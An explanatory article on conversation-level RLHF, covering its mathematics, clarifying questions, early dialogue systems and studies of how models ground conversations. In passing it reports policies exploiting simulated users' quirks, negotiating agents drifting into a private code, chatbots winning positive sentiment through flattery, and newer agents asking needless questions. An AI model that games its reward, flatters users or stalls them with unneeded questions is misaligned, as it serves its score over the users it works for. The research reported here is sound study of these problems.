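# Multi-turn and conversation-level RLHF

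## What changes when a whole conversation is trained instead of one reply?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people prefer. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text, and it did much to turn such models into chat assistants. In RLHF, the model usually writes one reply to a prompt and gets a score for that reply alone. Multi-turn RLHF methods train on the whole conversation, so the training signal for each reply also depends on what happens after it.

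### RLHF on a single reply

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the standard recipe into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a model on example requests and answers until it follows instructions. Next, people compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a number. Finally, reinforcement learning shifts the first model towards replies with high reward. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

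The reward model rests on an old statistical model of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ for two replies, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward. The probability that a person prefers $y$ is then

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A reply that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons between them. Training the reward model minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the choices people made.

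In the reinforcement learning step, the language model is the policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$, which gives each possible reply a probability. Most RLHF systems improve it with a policy gradient. They sample some replies, score them, and raise or lower the probability of each in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better than expected it scored. Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older standard, trains another network to predict it. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of replies to the same prompt and uses their average score, which avoids the memory use and complexity of the extra network. If four replies score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, GRPO subtracts the mean of 0.5 and divides by the standard deviation of about 0.28, giving advantages of roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Every token of a reply gets that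 reply's advantage.

A reward model only approximates what people like, and an optimizer that pushes hard enough will find text that scores well and reads badly. RLHF therefore adds a penalty for straying from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this step. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and a coefficient $\beta$ sets its strength. With prompts drawn from a dataset $D$, the whole objective is to maximize

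$$J_{\text{single}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Standard RLHF is mostly not reinforcement learning in the classical sense, in which an agent's action changes the situation it acts in next. Lambert points out that it has no state transitions, because prompts come from a fixed dataset and a reply doesn't influence which prompt comes next. Researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit, in which the agent sees a situation, acts once, receives a reward, and moves on to an unrelated situation.

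### The conversation as a decision process

In a conversation, what the assistant writes affects what the user writes next. The standard formalism for this is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transitions between states, and rewards. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan et al., 2024) applies it to a conversation of $H$ turns. The state at turn $t$ is the transcript so far, $s_t = (x_1, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, x_t)$, ending with the user's latest message. The action is the assistant's reply $y_t$. The transition is the arrival of the user's next message, $x_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, y_t)$, which is random because users can respond to the same reply in different ways. The reward $r(\tau)$ comes once, at the end, for the whole trajectory $\tau$, which contains all the messages from both sides.

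A single reply is already a sequence of decisions, in which the model picks a token, adds it to the text, and picks the next. A conversation also includes text that someone else writes between the model's replies, which the model can influence but cannot choose.

The multi-turn objective is

$$J_{\text{multi}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (\pi, T)}\Big[\, r(\tau) \;-\; \beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

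When a conversation has only one turn ($H = 1$), the multi-turn objective reduces to the single-turn one. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) prove in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that the sum of per-turn penalties exactly equals the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole conversations. The user's part cancels out because, given the same transcript, the user's next message has the same probability whichever model is replying.

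Leaving the KL penalty aside, the value function $V^{\pi}(s_t)$ is the expected final reward if the policy $\pi$ continues from transcript $s_t$. The Q-function $Q^{\pi}(s_t, y_t)$ is the same expectation after the assistant has given the reply $y_t$. The advantage is their difference, $A^{\pi}(s_t, y_t) = Q^{\pi}(s_t, y_t) - V^{\pi}(s_t)$. In a bandit, Q is the reply's score, but in a conversation it averages the final reward over the possible continuations by the user and the assistant, so it can't be determined from the reply alone.

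The least demanding substitute for all three is to have GRPO compare finished conversations. *MemAgent*, a system for reading long documents in chunks, samples several complete runs on the same question, gives each a single final score, and assigns the resulting advantage to every token in the run. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) applies this method to dialogue, scoring each conversation by its outcome. A good reply in a conversation that went badly is therefore penalized as much as a bad reply in the same conversation.

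In many conversations, what matters most is what the user wants, and the transcript may not contain it. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user holds a complete specification of the task, while the assistant sees only a shortened request and the answers to its questions. This makes the problem partially observable. *DRIFT* (2026), which trains models to correct their answers over several attempts, follows the usual approach of treating the full interaction history as the state, so that the next step depends on nothing else the model could have known. When the user's intention is hidden, $T$ then averages over all the users who could have written the transcript, and each new answer narrows the range of possible users. This approach works only while the whole transcript fits in the model's input. Once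 a system truncates or summarizes a long conversation, two different histories can give the policy the same input.

### Multi-turn data and multi-turn objectives

Much of the training called "multi-turn" still maximizes $J_{\text{single}}$, because the data contain long conversations but the objective covers only the next reply. According to Lambert, annotators usually compare replies only at the final prompt of a conversation. When they compare replies at every turn, the conversation continues from the chosen reply, and developers commonly unroll it into many separate prompts, each with its history attached. Gao and colleagues describe a more drastic version that optimizes only the last reply and treats everything before it as a single context. They warn that this causes covariate shift, because the model trains on histories that another model produced.

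*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) still follows this practice. It uses GRPO on conversations in which the user gives the conditions of a problem gradually. For a given history, it samples a group of next outputs and scores each by whether the answer passes a check and by how probable the response would be if the model had received all the conditions in one prompt. The score does not depend on anything that might happen after that output.

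Evaluation has the same split. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, separates static tests, where the history or the next question is written in advance, from interactive ones, where the reply changes what the user says next. MT-Bench, a widely used set of 80 two-turn dialogues, is static. Training is single-turn, however long the prompts are, if a reply's score could not change when the user reacts to it differently.

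Training each reply separately sometimes does no harm. *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026), which studies how to pick one of several models to answer each turn, shows that a dialogue splits into independent single-turn problems if later user messages don't depend on the earlier dialogue. This is rarely true of real users. A weaker condition can be enough, which is that a bad attempt doesn't prevent a later success. This holds in *COBALT* (2026), which trains models to write a program, see a failing test and try again. Under the best policy, the advantage of an attempt then reduces to its immediate reward minus the best immediate reward available, $A^*(s,a) = R(s,a) - \max_{a'} R(s,a')$, so it is sound to train each attempt greedily. The reduction fails for moves that help only later, such as asking the user a question.

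### To ask or to guess

Suppose a user asks when the football season starts. The word could mean soccer or the American game, an ambiguity that Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, also use as their illustration. Let the likelier reading be the right one with probability $p$. The assistant can answer on that reading or ask which game the user means. Score the finished conversation 1.0 if the first answer is right, 0.4 if it is wrong and the assistant repairs it later, and 0.8 if the assistant asks first and then answers correctly. These numbers are invented, but they are enough to work out the Q-function:

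$$Q(\text{guess}) = 1.0\,p + 0.4\,(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.6\,p, \qquad Q(\text{ask}) = 0.8.$$

At $p = 0.6$, guessing is worth 0.76 and asking is worth 0.80, so asking is better. The two are equal at $p = 2/3$, and by $p = 0.8$ guessing is better, at 0.88. A policy that asks half the time at $p = 0.6$ is worth 0.78, which gives asking an advantage of +0.02 and guessing an advantage of −0.02. A policy gradient with perfect estimates would therefore slowly make the policy ask more often.

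This would be slow with real samples. Each guessed conversation scores either 1.0 or 0.4, and 1.0 more often. It takes about 54 of them to bring the standard error of their average down to 0.04, the size of the gap to be detected.

Decision theory has a name for the quantity at stake, the value of information. Pranav M R and colleagues define it for a question $a$ after history $h$ as

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\Big[\max_{y}\, \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h, a, o]\Big] - \max_{y}\, \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h],$$

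where $o$ is the user's answer, $y$ the final output and $U$ its worth to the user. In words, it is the best one can expect to do after hearing the answer, minus the best one can expect to do now. In the football case at $p = 0.6$ that is 1.0 − 0.76 = 0.24. The extra exchange costs the user 0.2 (the gap between 1.0 and 0.8), which leaves a net gain of 0.04. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this into a rule: ask the question with the highest net value, and commit to an answer as soon as no question has a positive one. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has in essence the same rule.

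The break-even point depends on the stakes as well as on the assistant's uncertainty. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) combines the two in expected regret, the loss one expects from acting now instead of with full information. In this example, it is $(1-p) \times 0.6$, the chance of a wrong guess times the damage it does. If the wrong guess were irreparable and scored 0, the damage would be 1.0 and the assistant should ask whenever $p$ is below 0.8, so no single confidence threshold can be right for both cases. Dong and colleagues found the same when they compared their rule with hand-tuned thresholds on guessing games, diagnosis, flight choice and shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without any training, the rule matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, it looks only one question ahead, so it gives no value to a question whose answer is useless by itself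 but leads to a better question. A Q-function over the whole conversation would count that value.

Suppose a human rater compares the two candidate messages at $p = 0.6$ without seeing what follows. The guess is a complete answer with a 60% chance of being right, while the clarifying question answers nothing. A rater who scores each message by the help it has given so far will give them 0.6 and 0, and will prefer the guess at this and every other value of $p$. The 0.8 reward for asking comes two messages later. A reward model trained on such ratings will teach the policy to guess even when the finished conversation would have favored asking. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this is why assistants so often presume one reading of an ambiguous request. Lang and colleagues likewise argue that a rater can hardly judge a clarifying question without seeing the user's reaction and what the assistant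 does with it.

Zhang and colleagues have annotators answer the model's clarifying question and read the reply that follows before choosing between the question and a direct answer. The question wins if it leads more annotators to the answer they expected, and ties go to the direct answer. This fixes the case at $p = 0.6$ but gives the wrong result at $p = 0.8$. If every follow-up answer is right, asking satisfies everyone and guessing only 80%, so the rule favors asking, even though guessing is better once the burden of the extra exchange is counted.

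Even when raters compare complete conversations, their votes can favor guessing when asking is better on average. Suppose a right guess scores 1.0, asking scores 0.8, and a wrong guess scores 0.4. If the guess is right with probability $p = 0.6$, guessing wins 60% of the votes but averages only 0.76. Such votes determine the order of the three outcomes but not the distances between them. A reward model that happened to space them evenly would put the break-even at $p = 1/2$ and therefore choose the guess.

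Lang and colleagues compared training on single replies with training on whole conversations in a teaching task. They trained small T5 language models to play the teacher, while another model played the student and Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences. No humans served as student, rater or judge. One group of models learned from comparisons of single replies, though the labelling prompt asked for each reply's effect on the overall conversation. The other group learned from comparisons of complete lessons. With Gemini Ultra as judge, lessons from the model trained on complete conversations won 55% of comparisons at 770 million parameters and 82% at 3 billion. The researchers also tried a stronger single-turn baseline, which played both candidate replies out to the end of the lesson before comparing them. Conversation-level training still won about 59% of comparisons, with a smaller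 model, Flan-T5 XL, as judge. The researchers suggest that the baseline's labels become outdated because a reply's outcome depends on how the policy continues, and the policy changes during training.

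## How were dialogue systems trained before large language models?

Researchers were training systems on whole conversations about twenty years before chat assistants became common, mostly for telephone services that booked flights or found restaurants. In these services, a dialogue manager decides what to say next, such as asking for the date or confirming the destination. Designers normally wrote its rules by hand, tried a few versions on callers, and kept the best one. *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert, 2000) proposed treating the design as an optimization problem instead. It showed that, with some assumptions about transitions and costs, a dialogue system can be modeled as a Markov decision process, which Gao and colleagues later used for chat models.

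Supervised learning on logs of past calls can reproduce the most common strategy but can't find a better one. *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques for reinforcement-learning* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) points out that a log shows which action the system usually took, but not which one would have served the caller best in the long run.

### NJFun

*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) describes one of the few experiments of the period with real people. The system, NJFun, was a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey. It had to find out what type of activity the caller wanted, where, and at what time of day. The training covered whether NJFun should ask an open question ("How may I help you?") or a narrower one, and whether it should confirm the speech recognizer's answer or move on. Whether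 to confirm is the same problem as in the football example, except that the uncertainty comes from an unreliable recognizer instead of an ambiguous word.

The team compressed the history of each call into seven features, such as the recognizer's confidence and whether there had been trouble earlier in the call. This gave 62 possible states. In 42 of them NJFun had two sensible actions, so there were $2^{42}$ possible strategies, or about 4.4 trillion. To gather data, 54 AT&T employees held 311 conversations with a version that chose between the two actions at random. The researchers counted how often each action led from one state to another, which gave them estimated transition probabilities $\hat{P}$, and then solved

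$$Q(s,a) = \hat{R}(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The reward was +1 if NJFun's final database search was for exactly the activity, place and time in the caller's assigned task, and −1 otherwise. Earlier steps received no reward. The equation passes the final reward back through the states that led to it.

This could work with only 311 calls because many of them passed through the same states, so their outcomes could be pooled. Each call also gave information about every strategy that would have made some of the same choices. A chat model that treats the full transcript as its state loses this advantage because transcripts are almost never identical.

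The learned strategy began with an open-ended question, switched to more directive prompts if that failed, and asked users to confirm their answers mainly when the speech recognizer's confidence was low. Another 21 employees tested it in 124 conversations. Task completion rose from 52% to 64%, with a p-value of 0.059, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

The 52% came from the random version, which is a weak baseline. To compare the learned strategy with standard hand-written ones, the team averaged the outcomes of training calls that happened to follow each one. The learned strategy had the highest average, but each average came from 5 to 15 calls, and the second-best strategy, which always asked open questions and always confirmed, was not significantly worse.

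Callers' ratings of the improved NJFun did not differ significantly from those of the old version on any of five survey measures, which included ease of use and willingness to use it again. With the improved system, task completion rose from 46% to 69% on each person's last four tasks but fell from 66% to 55% on the first two. The drop wasn't significant, but the researchers suspected that training on six calls per person had tuned the strategy slightly towards practised users.

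### Tracking what the user might have meant

Speech recognizers of the time got 15% to 30% of words wrong in places such as cars and public spaces. NJFun recorded the recognizer's confidence but still committed to a single version of what the caller had said. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013) review the main alternative in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, treats the user's goal as hidden and keeps a probability for every possibility. These probabilities make up the belief state $b$. After the system takes action $a$ and hears $o$, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

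$$b'(s') = \eta\, P(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s),$$

where $\eta$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a caller is equally likely to want Thai or Chinese food, and the recognizer hears the right word 70% of the time. After it hears "Thai" once, the belief in Thai is 0.70. If recognition errors are independent, hearing "Thai" again raises the belief to 0.84, and a third time to 0.93. A caller can therefore gradually make up for recognition errors by repeating the request. If the recognizer then hears "Chinese", the belief in Thai falls back to 0.84, and the system needs no special procedure for handling the contradiction.

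The system chooses its action based on its whole belief about the user's goal, so it can ask a question when two goals are still plausible. A chat model must do this implicitly when users with different intentions could have produced the same transcript.

Computing an exact solution was infeasible because a moderately sized system could have more than $10^{10}$ states. Engineers therefore compressed the belief into roughly 5 to 25 features, most of them picked by hand, and the system chose its actions based on these features. Even then, standard algorithms needed about 100,000 conversations to train a policy.

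Most of these systems used one simple reward. A successful dialogue earned 20 points, and each turn cost one:

$$r(\tau) = 20 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{success}] - H.$$

The choice had some empirical support. Researchers using the PARADISE framework fitted a regression to predict users' satisfaction ratings from measurable properties of the dialogue, and success and length were usually the best predictors.

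The ratio of 20 to 1 also determines how cautious the system should be. If an uncorrected mistake ruins the dialogue and one extra turn is enough to confirm a detail, then by the break-even calculation from the football example, the system should confirm any detail it is less than 95% sure of. If a success were worth only 5 points, the threshold would be 80%. The designer's choice of points therefore determines how often the system asks users to confirm details, and the reward penalizes useful and irritating questions equally.

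### Simulated users and the policies that exploited them

Researchers could not recruit people for 100,000 conversations with a half-trained system, so they built simulated users. Most of these used labelled intentions instead of words. For example, "I want to go to London" became a tag for giving a destination, with London as its value. The simplest simulator, a bigram model from 1997, picked the user's next move based on how often real users had made it after the system's last move. It had no memory of earlier turns, so it could contradict itself. The 2006 survey by Schatzmann and colleagues gives the example of a simulated caller who is flying from New York and also answers New York when asked for a destination. Later simulators gave the user a fixed goal, and some added a crude memory, but this required hand-written rules or hand-set probabilities.

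In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues tested how much the choice of simulator affected the learned policy. They built three simulators from the same 697 recorded conversations with flight-booking systems and trained a policy against each one, using the 20-point reward. They then scored each policy on how many of four details (origin, destination, date and time) it obtained and confirmed, minus a point per action.

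The policy trained on the bigram user simulator scored 129.9 against that simulator, while the best hand-written system had scored 108.2 with real callers. The same policy scored 62.9 against a more sophisticated simulator with a goal and a memory. The policy had learned to repeat a detail back and wait for a reply. The bigram simulator often replied, but the more sophisticated one, like many people, usually said nothing when the detail was right, so the policy lost points turn after turn.

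The policies trained on the better simulators still performed well when the researchers switched simulators, but they asked for too much at once. All three policies opened by asking for all four details, and on average they asked for more than 90% of the missing details at each step, compared with 24% to 43% for the hand-written systems. A real caller might respond by hanging up or giving an answer that the recognizer could not process, but none of the simulators included this behavior. Young and colleagues recommend training on one simulator and testing on another to detect policies that have learned one simulator's quirks, although this misses policies that depend on a mistake all the simulators share.

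The simulated user could also be trained along with the system. *Multi-Agent Task-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning with Role-Aware Reward Decomposition* (Takanobu, Liang and Huang, 2020) started with two policies that imitated human conversations about hotels, trains and restaurants, then improved both by reinforcement learning. Only the user agent was given the goal, and only the system agent could search the database. A single shared reward would penalize the system for the user's mistakes, so the paper split the reward into three parts. The system was penalized for answering late, and the user for requesting information before stating all its requirements. Both shared a reward for finishing the task, minus a penalty for each turn. Each part had its own value function, and the system's policy gradient used the sum of the system's own advantage and the shared one, $A^S + A^G$.

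Task success between the two agents rose from 49.7% to 70.1%. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the simulated user. Training the user raised success with a rule-based system from 51.7% to 83.7%, while training the system raised success with a standard rule-based user only from 84.2% to 87.7%. Training one value function on the summed rewards gave 66.6% between the two agents, 3.5 points less than using separate rewards and value functions. Splitting them distinguishes the system's share of the credit from the user's, but each value function must still learn which turn mattered. Human judges also preferred the trained agents, but they read transcripts rather than talking to the system.

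### Learning to write the words

The systems described so far chose from a list of actions and took their wording from templates or fixed prompts. Neural dialogue models generated the words themselves, so optimization could change their language as well as their strategy.

Neural dialogue models often said "I don't know" and ended the conversation. In 2016 Li, Monroe and colleagues tried to fix this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*. They trained a model on film subtitles, had two copies of it talk to each other for up to five turns, and applied a policy gradient to the total reward, which they wrote by hand. A reply scored well if it was unlikely to provoke a dull answer, differed from what the same speaker had said before, and fitted the preceding messages.

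When judges compared single replies, they preferred the new model 40% of the time and a baseline trained without the conversation-level reward 36% of the time. When they compared whole simulated dialogues, they preferred the new model 72% of the time and the baseline 12%. The improvement was therefore mostly in how the conversation developed, which ratings of single replies hardly captured. However, the model sometimes repeated the same few exchanges in a loop, because the reward penalized repetition only between a speaker's consecutive messages. The reward also did not account for what a user might want from the conversation.

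*Deal or No Deal?*, published by Lewis, Yarats and colleagues in 2017, replaced the hand-written qualities with a score from a game. Two players had to divide books, hats and balls that were worth different amounts to each player, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. A model first learned to imitate 5,808 human negotiations, then practised for points. Each word it wrote received credit based on the final score, with less for earlier words. When the model also simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing a reply, it averaged 8.3 points in negotiations with the imitation-only version, which averaged 4.2.

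When both negotiating agents learned at once, their language drifted away from human English. The score depended only on the deal, so the agents could settle on any code they both understood. To prevent this, the researchers kept one agent fixed as the imitation model and mixed further imitation training into the other's practice. This kept the language recognizable but did not guarantee that the tactics would work on people. Human opponents walked away without a deal more often when they faced the agent that bargained harder.

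In *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Jaques, Shen and colleagues put chatbots online, recorded their conversations with real people, and trained new models on this fixed log. The training objective included staying close to human language. The rewards came from signs in the conversations, such as laughter, positive sentiment and the length of users' messages, so no one had to give ratings.

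Learning from a log has a particular danger. The training rule looks for the next word with the highest estimated value, and among some 20,000 words there will always be a few that the log never tested and whose value the model overestimates. Since the policy never talks to anyone during training, nothing corrects the error. The researchers lowered uncertain estimates and also kept the policy close to a language model $p$ that they had trained beforehand on human text. For each word, the reward became

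$$\frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \log p(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $c$ is a constant. On average, the last two terms equal minus the KL divergence between the policy and $p$, so this is the same trade-off as in $J_{\text{multi}}$, with $c$ in the role of $\beta$. A word that $p$ considers very unlikely now costs a great deal, however good its estimated value. In a test with 80 users, the resulting models did significantly better than earlier offline methods. The penalty keeps the language plausible, but it can't make the rewards right, and a chatbot can bring out positive sentiment with fluent flattery.

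### What pretrained language models changed

NJFun's designers could check that both options in every state would make sense to a caller. But with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are about $10^{86}$ possible twenty-word strings, too many for a table of values, and choosing among them at random produces nonsense. Pretrained language models made this space usable because most of their samples are sensible replies. Policy gradient training can start from a pretrained model, and the KL penalty can keep the policy close to it. Pretrained models also removed the need to design a state by hand, since they read the transcript directly.

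Simulated users also became much easier to build. The flight-booking experiments needed hundreds of recorded conversations with a label on every message, and their simulators could respond only to a fixed list of action types. Now a developer can give a language model a goal and instructions to act as a user, and it will answer whatever the assistant writes. But a prompted user that patiently answers four questions at once would teach an assistant to ask several questions at once, as the flight-booking policies learned to do in 2005.

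## Does training on single replies make assistants ask too few questions?

Standard RLHF does not explicitly penalize questions the way the telephone systems penalized each turn, so how often a chat model asks them depends on which replies its training favored. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that comparing single messages teaches models to guess instead of asking. If they are right, assistants should ask less often than people do at the same point in a conversation, and their rate of asking should fall during preference training.

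### Replaying human conversations

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) tested both predictions. Grounding is linguists' term for what speakers do to make sure they understand each other. The researchers studied three kinds of message that serve this purpose, which they call grounding acts. A clarification checks what the other person meant ("Do you mean...?"), a follow-up question asks for more about something the speaker has already understood, and an acknowledgement signals understanding ("I see").

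The researchers took 100 human conversations from each of three settings: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the preceding conversation and had it write the next message in that role. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in the human's message and the model's. GPT-3.5 produced 64% fewer follow-ups, 83% fewer acknowledgements and 85% fewer clarifications than the humans, an average of 77.5% fewer grounding acts. It never clarified anything in the support and persuasion conversations.

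The gap varies by setting, and the counting method widens it. In the English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 11.6% of its messages and the teachers in 12.0% of theirs. The researchers counted an acknowledgement only when the message did nothing else, so a reply that opens with "I understand" and then gives advice does not count. Part of the difference in acknowledgements therefore comes from differences in message length.

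Frequency alone is also a poor target, since a model that asked a question in every reply would be annoying. The researchers therefore used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, to measure whether the model used each act in the same places as the human. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, GPT-3.5 averaged about 11 for follow-ups, 11 for acknowledgements and 0.2 for clarifications. When pairs of counsellors each wrote the next message for the same 50 emotional-support excerpts, their agreement was about 36, 29 and 48, although the 48 rests on only four clarifications.

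### What preference training changed

To look for the cause, the team trained the open model Mistral 7B on public data, first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example dialogues and then with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. They also tested versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had trained on human preferences with DPO or PPO. The table gives the share of messages in the emotional-support dialogues that contain each act, with agreement with the human supporters in brackets.

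| | Follow-up, % | Acknowledgement, % | Clarification, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| Mistral, SFT | 20.0 (18.5) | 12.1 (26.9) | 0.5 (12.4) |
| Mistral, SFT + DPO | 16.0 (15.3) | 19.1 (19.3) | 0.9 (9.8) |
| Llama, before fine-tuning | 15.6 (18.2) | 15.3 (22.8) | 3.0 (14.5) |
| Llama, SFT | 15.2 (19.1) | 16.7 (28.6) | 2.2 (14.4) |
| Llama, SFT + DPO | 11.2 (12.1) | 16.1 (18.2) | 2.1 (5.2) |
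| Llama, SFT + PPO | 12.1 (13.2) | 14.1 (19.5) | 2.6 (6.5) |

Preference training lowered the rate of follow-up questions every time, by about a fifth to a quarter. It also lowered agreement with the human supporters on all three grounding acts. The rate of clarifications, which the conjecture is about, did not fall in the same way. In Mistral it rose slightly, from about 5 messages in 1,100 to about 10. In Llama the biggest fall came during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, and PPO then raised the rate a little. The reported 7.0% average fall in grounding acts under PPO combines falls of 20% in follow-ups and 16% in acknowledgements with a 15% rise in clarifications.

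These results support the claim that preference training makes a model ask fewer follow-up questions and use grounding acts at points that match human use less well, but they don't show that it makes a model clarify less. The drop in agreement is less certain than the table suggests, because the margins of error are wide (12.4 ± 16.1 for Mistral's clarifications after SFT). Better evidence comes from ten snapshots of Mistral during DPO, in which agreement fell as training went on for all three acts, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89. Ten snapshots during SFT had no such trend. However, this was a single DPO run, and it started from the SFT snapshot with the highest agreement, so some of the decline could be regression to the mean.

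The team also found that in UltraFeedback, the dataset used for Mistral's DPO stage, 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question of some kind, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. The conjecture predicts this bias, but UltraFeedback's preferences are synthetic, so the bias did not come directly from human raters. More importantly, the team did not train the same model on judgments of whole conversations, so the experiments can't separate the effect of judging single replies from that of other features of the preference data.

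A model can recognize that a question is ambiguous and still answer it without asking for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When the prompt asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. Most also called many clear questions ambiguous, so their recognition was weaker than those figures suggest. When the prompt asked for an answer, the models nearly always gave one, and none asked for clarification on more than about 5% of ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made clarification even rarer. Su and Cardie attribute the lack of clarification to rewards that favor direct answers, but they did no training to test this.

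Telling a model to ask more questions did not help much. *Grounding Gaps* instructed GPT-3.5 to clarify and follow up where necessary, and the model's follow-up rate rose from 10.8% to 42.3%, far above the human supporters' 27.9%. Its few clarifications agreed with the humans' slightly less than chance would predict.

### Who repairs misunderstandings in real logs

Replayed dialogues don't show what happens after the model fails to ask. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied this in logs of real use from Microsoft's Bing Chat and WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models. They compared these logs with MultiWOZ, a set of dialogues in which a person plays the booking assistant, and used GPT-4o-mini to label the messages.

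The users did most of the work of sorting out misunderstandings. Corrections ("I meant JavaScript, not Python") and rewordings of an earlier request made up about 23% of their messages to the AI assistants, compared with 7% when a person played the assistant. In WildChat, 10.7% of sessions by returning users began by repeating or correcting a request from the previous half hour. The AI assistants gave longer answers than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for the human assistants. A longer answer can partly replace a clarifying question, since it may cover several readings of the request, but the user has to find the relevant part.

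AI assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their messages and their users did so in 6%, which is the basis for the paper's claim in its abstract that models were three times less likely than humans to clarify. Human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in 2% of their messages. MultiWOZ covers narrower tasks, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but the logs give no direct evidence that a human assistant would have clarified more often. The evidence on follow-up questions is stronger. Users of the AI assistants asked about 16 times as many as the assistants did, while users in MultiWOZ asked only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants.

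Trouble also tended to continue. In WildChat, the chance that a user's first message signalled a misunderstanding was 12%, but after one such message the chance that the next was another rose to 30%. In Bing Chat it rose from 8% to 32%. The researchers describe this as failures compounding. It could also mean that some requests are hard from the start, such as a prediction for a football match from a model with no access to current information. An early question might have prevented some of the later corrections, but the logs can't say how many. (Whether a model's accuracy also falls over several turns is a separate matter.)

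To test models directly, the team first trained a small model to predict, from a request alone, whether the user would later have to correct something, clarify, or follow up. It did only modestly better than chance, scoring 0.61 where guessing gives 0.5. The team used its most confident correct predictions to build RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 real requests that tests whether a model asks a question when, and only when, one is needed. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time when one was.

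Llama 3.1 8B reached 54% when the predictor decided whether to add an instruction to ask. However, a separately trained predictor of the same kind had chosen the test requests, so some of this improvement would appear even if both predictors were wrong about what users need. The paper gives another possible cause of the reluctance to ask, which is that models tend to answer instructions even before anyone trains them to, probably because their pretraining text contains many instructional articles.

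### Newer models that ask too much

By late 2025, some models asked too many questions, at least as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed important details from the instructions for three sets of tasks and gave each model a tool for questioning a simulated user. On tasks that required online tools, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 97% of runs and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. On code repairs, the figures were 81% and 0%.

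Asking often helped. GPT-5.2 solved 42% of the tool-use tasks in at least one of three attempts when it couldn't ask questions, and 74% when it could. But it gained less from each question than any other model on those tasks, and an LLM judge found needless questions in 38% of the runs in which it asked any. The number of questions also depended on the prompt. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its prompt described a user waiting to answer, and 124 when it described a busy executive.

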